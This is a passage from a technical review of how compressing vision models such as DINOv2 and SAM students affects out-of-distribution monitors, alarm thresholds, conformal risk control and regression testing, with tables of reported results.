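To explain how shorter vectors can preserve the angles, Mannix and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a linear map can approximately preserve the distances within a set of points if the new vectors are long enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. In practice, classifying ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours was 82.1% accurate with the base-size teacher's features, both before and after the head shortened them.

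CosPress doesn't train the student to copy the length of the teacher's feature vectors, because the student's loss doesn't depend on length. An engineer who wants a Mahalanobis monitor on a CosPress student should probably divide each feature vector by its length first, as *Mahalanobis++* recommends.

### Similar accuracy, very different monitors

Mannix and colleagues used both methods to distil DINOv2 encoders on ImageNet, with the same code and 300 passes through the images. They built a nearest-neighbour monitor for each encoder from 12,812 ImageNet images, about 1% of the collection, with k = 10. The near OOD images come from two collections chosen to resemble ImageNet, and the far OOD images from three less similar collections. The table gives percentages. ViT-Ti, ViT-S and ViT-B are the tiny, small and base sizes.

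| Encoder | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Linear classifier accuracy | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus, ViT-S to ViT-Ti | 73.0 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 74.2 |
| CosPress, ViT-S to ViT-Ti | 74.3 | 76.6 | 70.5 | 91.0 |
| Proteus, ViT-B to ViT-S | 79.8 | 82.0 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| CosPress, ViT-B to ViT-S | 80.4 | 82.3 | 73.5 | 92.9 |
| Meta's own distilled ViT-S | 79.0 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 92.7 |

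The two ViT-S students differ by 0.6 points in nearest-neighbour accuracy but by 31 points in AUROC on far OOD images. The Proteus student is slightly more accurate than Meta's, but as a monitor it is nearly useless on near OOD images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepts 94.6% of near OOD images, compared with 73.8% for the CosPress student. CosPress therefore makes the monitor much better, but still not good at near OOD detection.

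The failure was also uneven. The next table gives the AUROC on each collection.

| Unfamiliar images | Proteus ViT-S | CosPress ViT-S | Meta's ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 53.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| NINCO (near) | 68.6 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 39.9 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 61.7 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| Textures (far) | 84.2 | 88.7 | 87.0 |

On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, the Proteus monitor did worse than chance, so it tended to rate those photographs as more familiar than ImageNet's own. It worked fairly well on close-up textures, so testing it only on textures would not have revealed this problem. With the tiny student, Proteus beat CosPress on textures, by 89.5% to 86.6%.

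Mannix and colleagues retrained Proteus, a competing method, themselves and may not have achieved its best performance. They also don't report how much the AUROC varies between training runs, but the gap on far OOD images is large at both sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Their claim that CosPress reproduces the teacher's detection performance has less support. They give no AUROC for the ViT-B teacher, so the claim can be checked only for the tiny student, whose AUROC is about 2 points below its ViT-S teacher's on both kinds of unfamiliar image.

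Robustness and segmentation tests would not have revealed the failure either. The next table gives classification accuracy on four sets of shifted images, which Ponnock and Qin also used, and mean IoU on Pascal VOC with a linear segmentation head.

| Encoder | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus ViT-Ti | 64.3 | 25.5 | 37.8 | 11.4 | 70.5 |
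| CosPress ViT-Ti | 64.9 | 27.9 | 40.7 | 13.2 | 71.1 |
| Proteus ViT-S | 72.2 | 38.4 | 50.0 | 29.6 | 77.3 |
| CosPress ViT-S | 72.5 | 40.4 | 52.3 | 31.5 | 77.9 |
| Meta's ViT-S | 70.9 | 41.2 | 53.7 | 33.5 | 81.2 |

CosPress is better in every comparison, but never by more than 3 points. On Pascal VOC, the two methods differ by 0.6 points at both sizes. Meta's ViT-S leads by more than 3 points on that dataset, which Mannix and colleagues attribute partly to its additional training on larger images. Meta also used a much larger private image collection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distillation method.

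Classification accuracy was also a poor predictor of segmentation quality. When the researchers replaced the tiny student's ViT-S teacher with the larger ViT-B, CosPress's nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 74.3% to 75.6%, but its mean IoU on Pascal VOC fell from 71.1% to 69.7%.

In all of these OOD tests, the task is to decide whether a whole image is unfamiliar. They don't show whether a student's patch features would support a monitor such as PixOOD, which has to find an object such as a crate on an otherwise ordinary road. CosPress is a promising candidate because it preserves angles between patches. Running PixOOD on CosPress and Proteus students would test this directly.

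### Feature monitors on pruned networks

The evidence on pruning is more encouraging, but it comes from image classifiers. In *Average of Pruning*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) removed close to 90% of the individual weights from two convolutional networks. They pruned the smallest weights in nine rounds, and after each round they reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trained again. They also averaged the network's weights over the later part of training. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. ViM is a monitor that combines the features with the class scores.

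| Network and familiar images | Nearest neighbour, original → pruned | ViM, original → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 → 95.0 | 94.2 → 95.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.4 → 84.4 | 81.0 → 86.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 → 95.9 | 96.3 → 96.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.5 → 83.6 | 84.0 → 85.7 |

Detection improved in every case, while accuracy on familiar images stayed about the same or rose slightly. Some of the gain may come from averaging the weights rather than from pruning. Cheng and colleagues separated the two effects only for a monitor based on the classifier's confidence. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pruning alone raised that monitor's AUROC from 91.6% to 92.9%, and averaging added another 0.4 points.

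Their explanation is that an oversized network memorises its training images and learns many weak, noisy features that familiar and unfamiliar images share. These features make the two kinds of image look alike, and pruning removes some of these features. This fits their finding that AUROC rose and then fell as they pruned more, since heavy pruning also removes useful features. Removing weights at random made detection worse.

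The gains were much smaller on ImageNet. After Cheng and colleagues removed 80% of ResNet-50's weights in one step, ViM's AUROC rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points on three collections. An oversized network trained on small photographs may benefit more from pruning than an encoder trained on millions of varied images. The experiments also removed individual weights, so they provide little evidence about removing whole attention heads and neurons from SAM.

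Comparing one original network with one pruned network can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues found that AUROC could change sharply between checkpoints from the end of the same training run, even though test accuracy was stable. A small difference in AUROC after pruning may therefore not be caused by pruning.

*On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues, 2022) compared eight pruning methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier. All but one generally maintained the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. The monitor used the classifier's confidence, so this is only indirect evidence about monitors that read internal features.

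The exception was Edge-popup, which selects weights to keep without retraining them. In a separate experiment, Ayle and colleagues used it to remove half the weights while optimising for accuracy on noisy images. The network's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 66.2% to 70.0%, but its monitor got worse at detecting photographs of house numbers, with AUROC falling from 90.3% to 78.0%.

### Activation-pattern monitors

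Some monitors record the behaviour of individual neurons instead of distances between vectors. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes two kinds. A min-max monitor stores the lowest and highest values that each neuron in a layer takes on the training images, and raises an alarm when a new image produces a value outside that range. An on-off monitor converts each neuron's value to 0 or 1, for instance by its sign, and raises an alarm when the resulting pattern is not among those stored from the training images.

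Structured pruning directly affects these monitors because it can delete the neurons they check. Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 on the training images. If pruning deletes the neuron and the software substitutes 0 for its output, a min-max monitor raises an alarm on every image. If the neuron survives but its output now ranges from 0.1 to 1.1, the old monitor flags some familiar images with outputs below 0.2 and accepts unfamiliar ones with outputs between 1.1 and 1.5.

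Pruning may damage a monitor less if the monitor uses only the most important neurons. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), one monitor for stop signs used a quarter of a layer's 84 neurons, selected by their gradients. Taylor pruning also uses gradients, so it would probably keep many of the same neurons. No published study appears to have tested activation-pattern monitors on pruned networks.

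### Old and refitted monitors

After compressing a model, an engineer can keep the monitor fitted to the original features or refit it to the new ones. If the compressed model's feature vectors have a different length, the old monitor can't run, and the engineer will notice. Keeping the old monitor is riskier when the compressed encoder has the same output shape as the original, as with SlimSAM or MobileSAM, because the monitor still runs and produces plausible scores.

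Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.04 on familiar images, and pruning adds 0.6 to it on every image. For a typical familiar image, the value rises from 0 to 0.6, so a Mahalanobis monitor fitted before pruning adds 0.6²/0.04 = 9 to its score, which can cause a false alarm. For an unfamiliar image whose value was −0.6, the value rises to 0 and the feature's contribution falls from 9 to 0, which can cause the monitor to miss the image.

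Refitting the monitor with the new mean corrects both errors. But if pruning gives familiar and unfamiliar images the same value, refitting can't separate them. An engineer can distinguish these problems by testing the old and refitted monitors on the same images. If only the old one fails, its stored summary is out of date. If both fail, the new features may no longer separate the images in a way this monitor can use.

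Mannix et al. and Cheng et al. fitted each monitor to the compressed network's own features. Their results therefore don't show how a monitor fitted before compression would perform afterward, and an outdated fit can't explain the poor results for Proteus.

Some monitors take more work to refit than others. For a nearest-neighbour monitor, the engineer only has to rerun the familiar images through the new encoder. PixOOD takes longer because its etalons and classifier both depend on the features. On Cityscapes, Vojíř and colleagues needed about 17 hours on one data-centre GPU for the etalons and about 18 for the classifier.

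A refitted monitor may also flag different inputs from the original. Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024), in *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, tested this on BERT-large, a language model, and five smaller BERT models. They fine-tuned all six to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, gave each its own nearest-neighbour monitor, and tested the monitors on questions about news articles. BERT-large's monitor and a smaller model's monitor both flagged between 0.4% and 26% of the inputs that at least one of them flagged, depending on the smaller model.

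The lowest figure, DistilBERT's, may be a side effect of the threshold. DistilBERT had almost no overlap with any of the other models, so it may have flagged very few inputs. But the models also disagreed about which inputs were similar, a comparison that needs no threshold. After fine-tuning, BERT-large and each smaller model shared on average only one or two of an input's ten nearest neighbours.

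Size and compression may not explain all of the disagreement. Two separately trained copies of BERT-large might also disagree, but Rai and colleagues didn't make that comparison. They also count BERT-base as a compressed model, although it and BERT-large were released together as the two original versions.

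## Alarm thresholds and separate monitoring models

After compression, a monitor's alarm threshold may no longer suit its scores. Choosing a new threshold fixes this only if the scores still separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones. With an alarm threshold of 1.645, the monitor flags 5% of familiar images and 64% of unfamiliar ones. For two normal distributions with this spread,

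AUROC = Φ((unfamiliar mean − familiar mean) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Here AUROC is 0.92. The table shows what happens if compression moves the means and the engineer keeps the old threshold.

| Change after compression | False alarms | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Both means rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 80% | 0.92 |
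| Both means fall by 0.5 | 1.6% | 44% | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar mean falls to 1 | 5% | 26% | 0.76 |

If both means move by 0.5, moving the threshold by the same amount restores the original detection and false alarm rates. If the unfamiliar mean falls to 1, no threshold restores both rates. Lowering the threshold to 0.645 brings detection back to 64% but raises false alarms to 26%. The gap between CosPress and Proteus students was a real example of this loss of separation.

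Operators will probably complain if false alarms increase. When both means fall, the monitor raises fewer alarms, which may look like an improvement even though it misses more than half of the unfamiliar images. An engineer can detect either change by rerunning the monitor on familiar images and counting alarms. But when only the unfamiliar mean falls, the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, and the engineer can detect the change only by testing on unfamiliar images.

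### Setting a threshold from an error target

An engineer may care less about false alarms than about how many of the accepted outputs are wrong. Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, set thresholds from a target error rate α. They first fine-tune a segmentation model to produce uncertainty scores for each pixel. They then run it on labelled images that they kept out of training, and group the pixels by predicted class. For each class and each possible threshold τ, they calculate

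error rate(τ) = wrong pixels with score ≤ τ / all pixels with score ≤ τ

The threshold for the class is the largest τ with an error rate of at most α. In use, the system accepts a pixel's label if its score is at or below the threshold for its predicted class, and otherwise marks the pixel as uncertain.

For example, suppose the model labels 1,000 held-out pixels as path and the target error rate is 1%. If the 800 pixels with the lowest scores include 8 errors, and accepting any more would push the error rate above 1%, the system accepts those 800. Suppose that after compression 850 pixels fall below the same threshold and 25 of them are wrong, an error rate of 2.9%. A new threshold might bring the rate back to 1%, but perhaps by accepting only 600 pixels.

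This procedure belongs to a family of methods called conformal risk control. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) covers any bounded loss that can only fall as the output becomes more cautious. For a SAM mask, the loss could be the share of the object's pixels that the mask misses. Lowering the probability cut-off enlarges the mask, so it can't increase this loss. With n held-out images and a loss between 0 and 1, the engineer chooses the least cautious setting for which

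average loss ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

With a target of 5% and 100 images, the average loss on those images must be at most 4.05%. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 5%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee requires the held-out and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with images drawn at random from the same source. The guarantee also holds only on average over the choice of held-out images and the new image. A model that misses the whole object in one image out of 20 and nothing in the other 19 has an average loss of 5%, so it could meet the target while failing completely on a rare case.

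The error rate used by Badjie and colleagues doesn't meet these conditions. Loosening their threshold can lower the error rate, because the newly accepted pixels may all be correct. Their selection formula also lacks the (1 − α)/n correction. They say the formula controls the error rate in expectation, up to sampling variability, but the standard theorem doesn't establish this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) study guarantees for losses that don't steadily fall.

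Badjie and colleagues tested three segmentation models on street scenes filmed from bicycles in Lisbon. Each model had two uncertainty scores, one for ambiguity in the image and one for the model's lack of knowledge, and the system accepted a pixel only if both were low enough. The table gives the reported percentage of accepted pixels that were wrong, for a target of 1%.

| Model | Path | Obstacle | Background |
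|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a segmentation head | 0.5 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| Mask2Former | 1.3 | 65.0 | 1.1 |
| SegFormer | 98.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each model has one class far above the target, but these three figures are hard to believe. Before filtering, 93% of the pixels that SegFormer labelled as path were correct. The system accepted 99% of path pixels, so at most about 7% of the accepted ones could be wrong. The large figures for DINOv2 and Mask2Former are also higher than their precision would allow. Either the results contain mistakes or the calculation differed from the stated definition. Badjie and colleagues conclude that SegFormer's uncertainty scores fail to identify many of its errors on paths, and recommend checking the error rate separately for each class and setting.

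A threshold chosen for the original model carries no guarantee for the compressed one. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains that the theory holds the trained model fixed. Setting a new threshold requires labelled images but no training. These images must also be independent of the training data, according to *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024). This should rule out the scoring images used for pruning and the transfer set used for distillation, since a compressed model may make unusually few errors on images used to compress it.

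A new threshold doesn't solve distribution shift, because foggy images aren't exchangeable with clear ones. When Badjie and colleagues tested the models on COCO photographs, uncertainty was less closely related to error. With a target of 1%, the DINOv2 system rejected 75% of the pixels in the person class, yet 8% of those it accepted were wrong.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Conformal methods set thresholds using a model's errors, whereas much research on monitors measures how well they recognise unfamiliar images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

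scope of f = {x : f(x) = correct answer for x}

An ideal monitor accepts every input within the network's scope and rejects all others. A different network usually has a different scope, so its ideal monitor is different too. Whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the training data, so the correct result of an OOD test does not change with the network.

They argue that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they gradually brightened images from CIFAR-10, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and any cutoff for calling the images out of distribution would be arbitrary. They also argue that even a perfect OOD detector raises some unnecessary alarms and misses errors on familiar images.

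Guérin and colleagues measured the second problem by simulating a perfect OOD detector, one that correctly labels every image as familiar or unfamiliar. They tested it with two classifier designs on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most tests. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered to fool the network.

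The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 500 of each, a perfect OOD detector, which flags only the unfamiliar images, misses 25 of 525 errors, or 5%. If a deployed system processes 900 familiar images for every 100 unfamiliar ones, the same detector misses 45 of 145 errors, or 31%. OOD tests with a higher proportion of unfamiliar images than in deployment can therefore make a monitor seem safer than it will be in use.

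Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were judged on detecting OOD images or errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images, was clearly the best at catching errors but didn't stand out at detecting OOD images. Excluding misclassified training images when fitting a simple version of this monitor raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

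A monitor with its own encoder produces the same scores before and after the segmentation model is compressed, so it can miss failures that compression introduces. Suppose the original model fails on 60 of 1,000 images and the monitor flags 45 of those, or 75%. The compressed model fails on the same 60 and on 40 more, mostly familiar scenes with thin poles or cables. If the monitor flags only 4 of the new failures, its detection rate falls to 49%. Its AUROC for unfamiliar images stays the same, so an OOD test wouldn't reveal this drop.

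Judging monitors by errors is harder for segmentation than for classification, though. An engineer would need someone to outline objects in images taken in fog, at night and in snow, whereas an OOD test needs only a record of which images came from which conditions. Guérin and colleagues say that error-based results are easy to compute because researchers have labelled datasets, which is true for small classification datasets. The engineer also has to decide what counts as an error. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a mask with an IoU of 0.69 is barely worse than one with 0.71. Defining failure as a low IoU would also ignore cases where the model misses a small pedestrian but segments the rest of the road scene very well.

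Flagging unfamiliar images can also be useful when the model happens to segment them correctly. When a car enters thick fog, its model may segment one frame correctly and the next one incorrectly. If nobody has tested the model in such fog, slowing down is reasonable even before the first error, although the error-based test counts that alarm as false.

The error-based result still deserves more weight when an engineer decides whether to install a compressed model, because wrong masks cause the harm. An OOD test remains useful for conditions with no labelled images.

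### Foundation-model features for driving

Keser and colleagues, whose driving monitor never uses the segmentation network, paired several image encoders with five ways of modelling the features of Cityscapes training images. The simplest way compares a new image's features with the average for the training images. The strongest results overall came from a normalising flow, a network g that reversibly converts the training features into values with a standard normal distribution. For an image with features f, the estimated density is

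log p(f) = log N(g(f)) + log |det J|

Here N is the standard normal density and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. The term with J accounts for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. A low density means the image is unlike the training images.

The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of unfamiliar images that a monitor accepts as familiar. The last two columns use the same encoder design (Swin-B). One version was trained only on ImageNet, and the other comes from Grounding DINO, a foundation model that finds objects described in words.

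| Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbour in the segmentation network | ImageNet encoder with flow | Grounding DINO encoder with flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects on the road | 78 | 44 | 16 |
| Artificially inserted objects | 91 | 53 | 2 |
| Heavy artificial fog | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| Artificial rain | 94 | 5 | 2 |

The separate monitor was much better than one that used the segmentation network's own features. It was weaker in mild or natural conditions, accepting 36% of images with light artificial fog and 35% of those with real rain. The best figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because Keser and colleagues chose the top encoders by their results on the test images. The method of modelling features mattered as much as the encoder. On the inserted objects, Grounding DINO's features gave an AUROC of 0.99 with the flow but only 0.60 with average similarity.

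Keser and colleagues then used this monitor with three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested on Indian roads. One of them, MobileNetV3, is a small network designed for mobile devices, not a compressed version of the other two. The table gives mean IoU, in percent, on the images the monitor rated most familiar.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
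| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

The same monitor helped all three networks without adjustment, which is useful for a developer who ships several model sizes. But the improvement was modest given how many images the filter removed. These averages also don't show how many of each network's worst failures the monitor caught, or whether it missed errors that only MobileNetV3 made.

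### Comparing a detector with a foundation model

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor directly on the errors of YOLOv8, a model that draws boxes around objects but doesn't segment them. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it.

Their monitor takes YOLOv8's internal features and a summary of the image from DINO, a foundation model. It converts each into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. It is trained on about 58,000 labelled COCO images to produce a small angle when YOLOv8 has found every person in the image and a large one when YOLOv8 has missed someone. Training does not change YOLOv8 or DINO.

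The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of safe images. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | COCO | Bad weather | Average of six shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| Nearest neighbour, YOLOv8 features | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| Trained on DINO features alone | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
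| Trained on both | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

The nearest-neighbour monitor was almost useless on ordinary COCO images because most misses there have little to do with unfamiliarity, which is consistent with Guérin and colleagues' argument. The monitor had an advantage on some strongly shifted images, such as sketches. The comparison with the full monitor isn't entirely fair, since only the trained monitors learned from examples of YOLOv8's misses.

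The paper's conclusion also overstates the results under shift. It gives a figure of about 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but the average for the shifted sets, which include cartoons and tattoos, is 34.2%. All these figures exclude people in rejected images, so they don't measure how many people the complete system would find.

Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test this monitor with a compressed detector, but it may need retraining if someone compresses the detector. Compression changes the features the monitor receives. It also changes which people the detector misses, so some of the training labels become wrong. The monitor is designed to raise an alarm by default: large angles between vectors trigger it, and two random vectors of 64 numbers are usually almost at right angles. That could help if compression scrambled the features, but a small, systematic change might leave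 the angles too small to trigger an alarm while the detector missed more people.

### Compressing the monitor itself

If a separate monitor is too large for the device, engineers can compress it too. Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, did this with variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder describes each image by a probability distribution over a few numbers, and training pushes the distributions for familiar images towards a standard normal. For one of these numbers, with mean μ and variance v, the distance from a standard normal is

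KL = ½ · (μ² + v − 1 − ln v)

A large distance suggests an unfamiliar image. Bansal and colleagues ran one of their monitors on a small robot car with a Jetson Nano, a low-power computer, to check for unusual brightness in images. Before compression, the monitor had about 17 million parameters and an AUROC of 0.852. Storing its weights in 8 bits made it about 3.7 times smaller and, in the best case, raised AUROC slightly. They report a 38% reduction in the monitor's running time, with AUROC within 1% of the original.

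The training loss is a poor guide to how much of a network can be pruned before detection gets worse. The loss stayed about the same until roughly 60% of the network had been removed, but AUROC had already dropped significantly after about 50%.

The other monitor examined motion between frames, and the researchers tested it on artificial rain and snow. They pruned half of the weights, removed the layer with the largest share of zeros, and trained the smaller network by distillation. They repeated these steps as long as AUROC stayed acceptable, then searched for the highest sparsity that still met the target. This cut running time by 20% on the GPU and 28% on the CPU and kept AUROC within 5% of the original.

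AUROC held up under moderate pruning because the distances rose by similar amounts for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The old threshold would then cause more false alarms, as in the example where both means rose, but AUROC doesn't reflect this. At about 90% sparsity, the distances collapsed for all inputs and AUROC fell sharply. A monitor that kept its old threshold might then hardly ever raise an alarm.

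Bansal and colleagues needed unfamiliar examples to decide how far to compress, so their results apply mainly to the brightness changes and weather they tested. Their monitors are also much smaller than the foundation models in the other designs, so the results don't show whether a compressed DINO or Grounding DINO encoder would still support a good monitor.

### What independence costs

The DINO encoder used by Zimmermann and colleagues has 86 million parameters, about nine times as many as all of MobileSAM. Adding it to a device that runs MobileSAM would use up much of the memory that compression saved. CLIP, a larger encoder with 427 million parameters, did no better than DINO. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge the overhead of running two models but don't measure the delay.

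They suggest running the monitor on only some video frames. If a camera records 30 frames a second and the monitor checks every tenth one, a new hazard can go unchecked for a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 5 metres. That delay may be acceptable for fog, which usually builds up slowly, but less so for a person stepping into the road. Skipping frames saves no memory if the monitor has to stay loaded.

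Small add-on networks such as those in *UncertainSAM* need far less compute than fully independent monitors because they reuse the segmentation model's own signals, but compression can then disrupt the monitor along with the model. Independent monitors are also worse at detecting failures, because some of the evidence that a model is about to fail exists only inside that model. On COCO, the monitor trained on DINO features alone reached 69.1%, compared with 84.5% for the one that also used the detector's features.

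A separate monitor is best suited to detecting changes in weather, lighting or surroundings, and a small one may be enough for that. Catching errors introduced by compression probably requires a monitor fitted to the compressed model. If the device has room for a large separate encoder, an engineer should also consider using that room for a larger segmentation model instead. In Keser and colleagues' test on Indian roads, MobileNetV3 scored 38.4% on the quarter of images that the monitor rated most familiar, while ResNet-50 scored 43.6% on all the images.

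## Testing a compressed model before it replaces the original

Before installing a compressed model, an engineer usually compares its error rate with the original's. If the original fails on 300 of 10,000 test images and the compressed model on 310, the error rate has risen from 3.0% to 3.1%, and most teams would accept that. But those totals can hide much larger changes in individual images:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
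|---|---|---|
| Original right | 9,500 | 200 |
| Original wrong | 190 | 110 |

Paired testing means running the original and compressed models on the same images and recording which images each model handles correctly. It needs no extra labels. Suppose the compressed model fails on 200 images that the original handled correctly, but succeeds on 190 where the original failed. If many of the 200 show cyclists at dusk, the system has become more dangerous even though its error rate has barely changed.

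The table also helps show whether the net change could be due to chance. If each of the 390 changed images had been equally likely to get better or worse, the difference between new failures and repairs would have a standard deviation of about 20, so a difference of 10 could easily be chance. Ten new failures and no repairs would raise the error rate by the same amount, but under the same assumption, the probability that all ten images got worse would be about 1 in 1,000.

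### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied this problem in updates to image classifiers. They call a new failure a negative flip and define

negative flip rate = images the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong / all images

In one experiment, two ResNet-152 classifiers trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights had the same accuracy of 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the images. If each network was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause new failures on 5.2% of all images.

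Some new failures after compression may come from retraining rather than the smaller size. Few engineers could afford to retrain SAM to measure this, but they could compress it twice with different random seeds and count the cases where one compressed model fails and the other doesn't.

Yan and colleagues also compare the negative flip rate with the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, which is (1 − old error rate) × new error rate. In the example, the expected rate is 0.97 × 0.031, or 3.0%, so the observed 2% is two-thirds of it. The share was only 30% for two separately trained ResNet-18 classifiers, so two-thirds would be a poor result for a compressed model that is supposed to behave like the original.

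*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) later reported that language models' answers also flipped, even in the early stages of pruning, when accuracy had not changed.

Duggal, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Regression-Free Neural Networks for Diverse Compute Platforms*, compared small and large ImageNet classifiers. They counted the images that only the small network got right, whereas the failures introduced by compression are on images that only the large network gets right. In one comparison, the small network was 73.7% accurate, a separately trained large one was 77.1% accurate, and only the small one was right on 4.25% of images. These figures imply that only the large one was right on 7.6% of images. Replacing it with the small one would therefore lower accuracy by 3.4 points but cause new failures on more than twice that share of images.

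When both networks came from a set of networks that share weights, the new failures fell to 5.9%, and the loss of accuracy was almost the same. This fits the earlier suggestion that a lightly pruned model stays closer to the original than a distilled student does.

Predicting which images will flip would save engineers work. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate them from other images. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) also found that flips in a compressed encoder were disproportionately common in cases where the full model was already unsure. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that predicted regressions on individual samples in every case. Uncertain images are a good place to start, but engineers who check only those will miss some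 new failures.

### Counting new failures in masks

A mask isn't simply right or wrong, so the engineer has to choose an IoU threshold τ. An object is then a new failure if

IoU of original ≥ τ and IoU of compressed < τ

With τ = 0.7, a drop in IoU from 0.71 to 0.69 counts as a new failure, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.72 doesn't. *MUSCLE* (2024) found many negative flips in text summarisation, also because continuous scores respond to small changes. One remedy is to count a new failure only if IoU also falls by at least 0.05, and to report separately every object that loses more than 0.1, regardless of τ.

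The engineer also has to choose whether to count new failures by image or by object. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) does the equivalent for graphs that describe a sentence, counting flips either for whole graphs or for their parts. The two rates can be very different. If 1% of objects are new failures and each image contains 20 objects that fail independently, about 18% of images contain at least one new failure.

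The test should use the same prompts and the same rule for choosing a mask for both models. Someone should also look at a sample of the new failures, because some will be harmless.

### How many rare cases a test needs

Finding no failures in a small test is weak evidence of safety. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

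p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a compressed model handles 30 foggy images without a failure, its failure rate in fog could still be as high as about 10%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an engineer needs 3,000 foggy images with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. If one image in 1,000 is foggy, finding 3,000 means searching about 3 million images.

A model that meets the limit may still not pass the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 cases without a failure.

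The cases must also be independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames of one wheelchair user in 100 seconds, but these frames are closer to one case than to 3,000.

Few segmentation models have a failure rate near zero in difficult conditions, so the bound is often more useful for failures that compression introduces. If the original fails on 40 of 300 night images and the compressed model fails on the same 40 and no others, the rate of new failures at night is probably below 1%.

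### A test sequence

An engineer can run the tests in the following order, with paired counts at each step.

1. **Shifted images.** The engineer runs both models on clean images, on several severities of each corruption, and on natural shifts such as scans from another hospital. *Lost in Pruning* advises keeping some types of shift out of compression and retraining altogether. These tests show where the compressed model starts to fail before the original does. They can't reveal failures in conditions that nobody included.

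Some of this testing needs no labels, because a small change to an image shouldn't change what is in it. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026), which reduces vision transformers without retraining, found that mirroring an image changed a classifier's prediction 1.1% of the time for the full model and 5.2% of the time for a version with a keep rate of 50%. For segmentation, the engineer could mirror the image and the prompt, then mirror the mask back and compare it with the original mask, although a model that gives the same wrong mask both times would pass.

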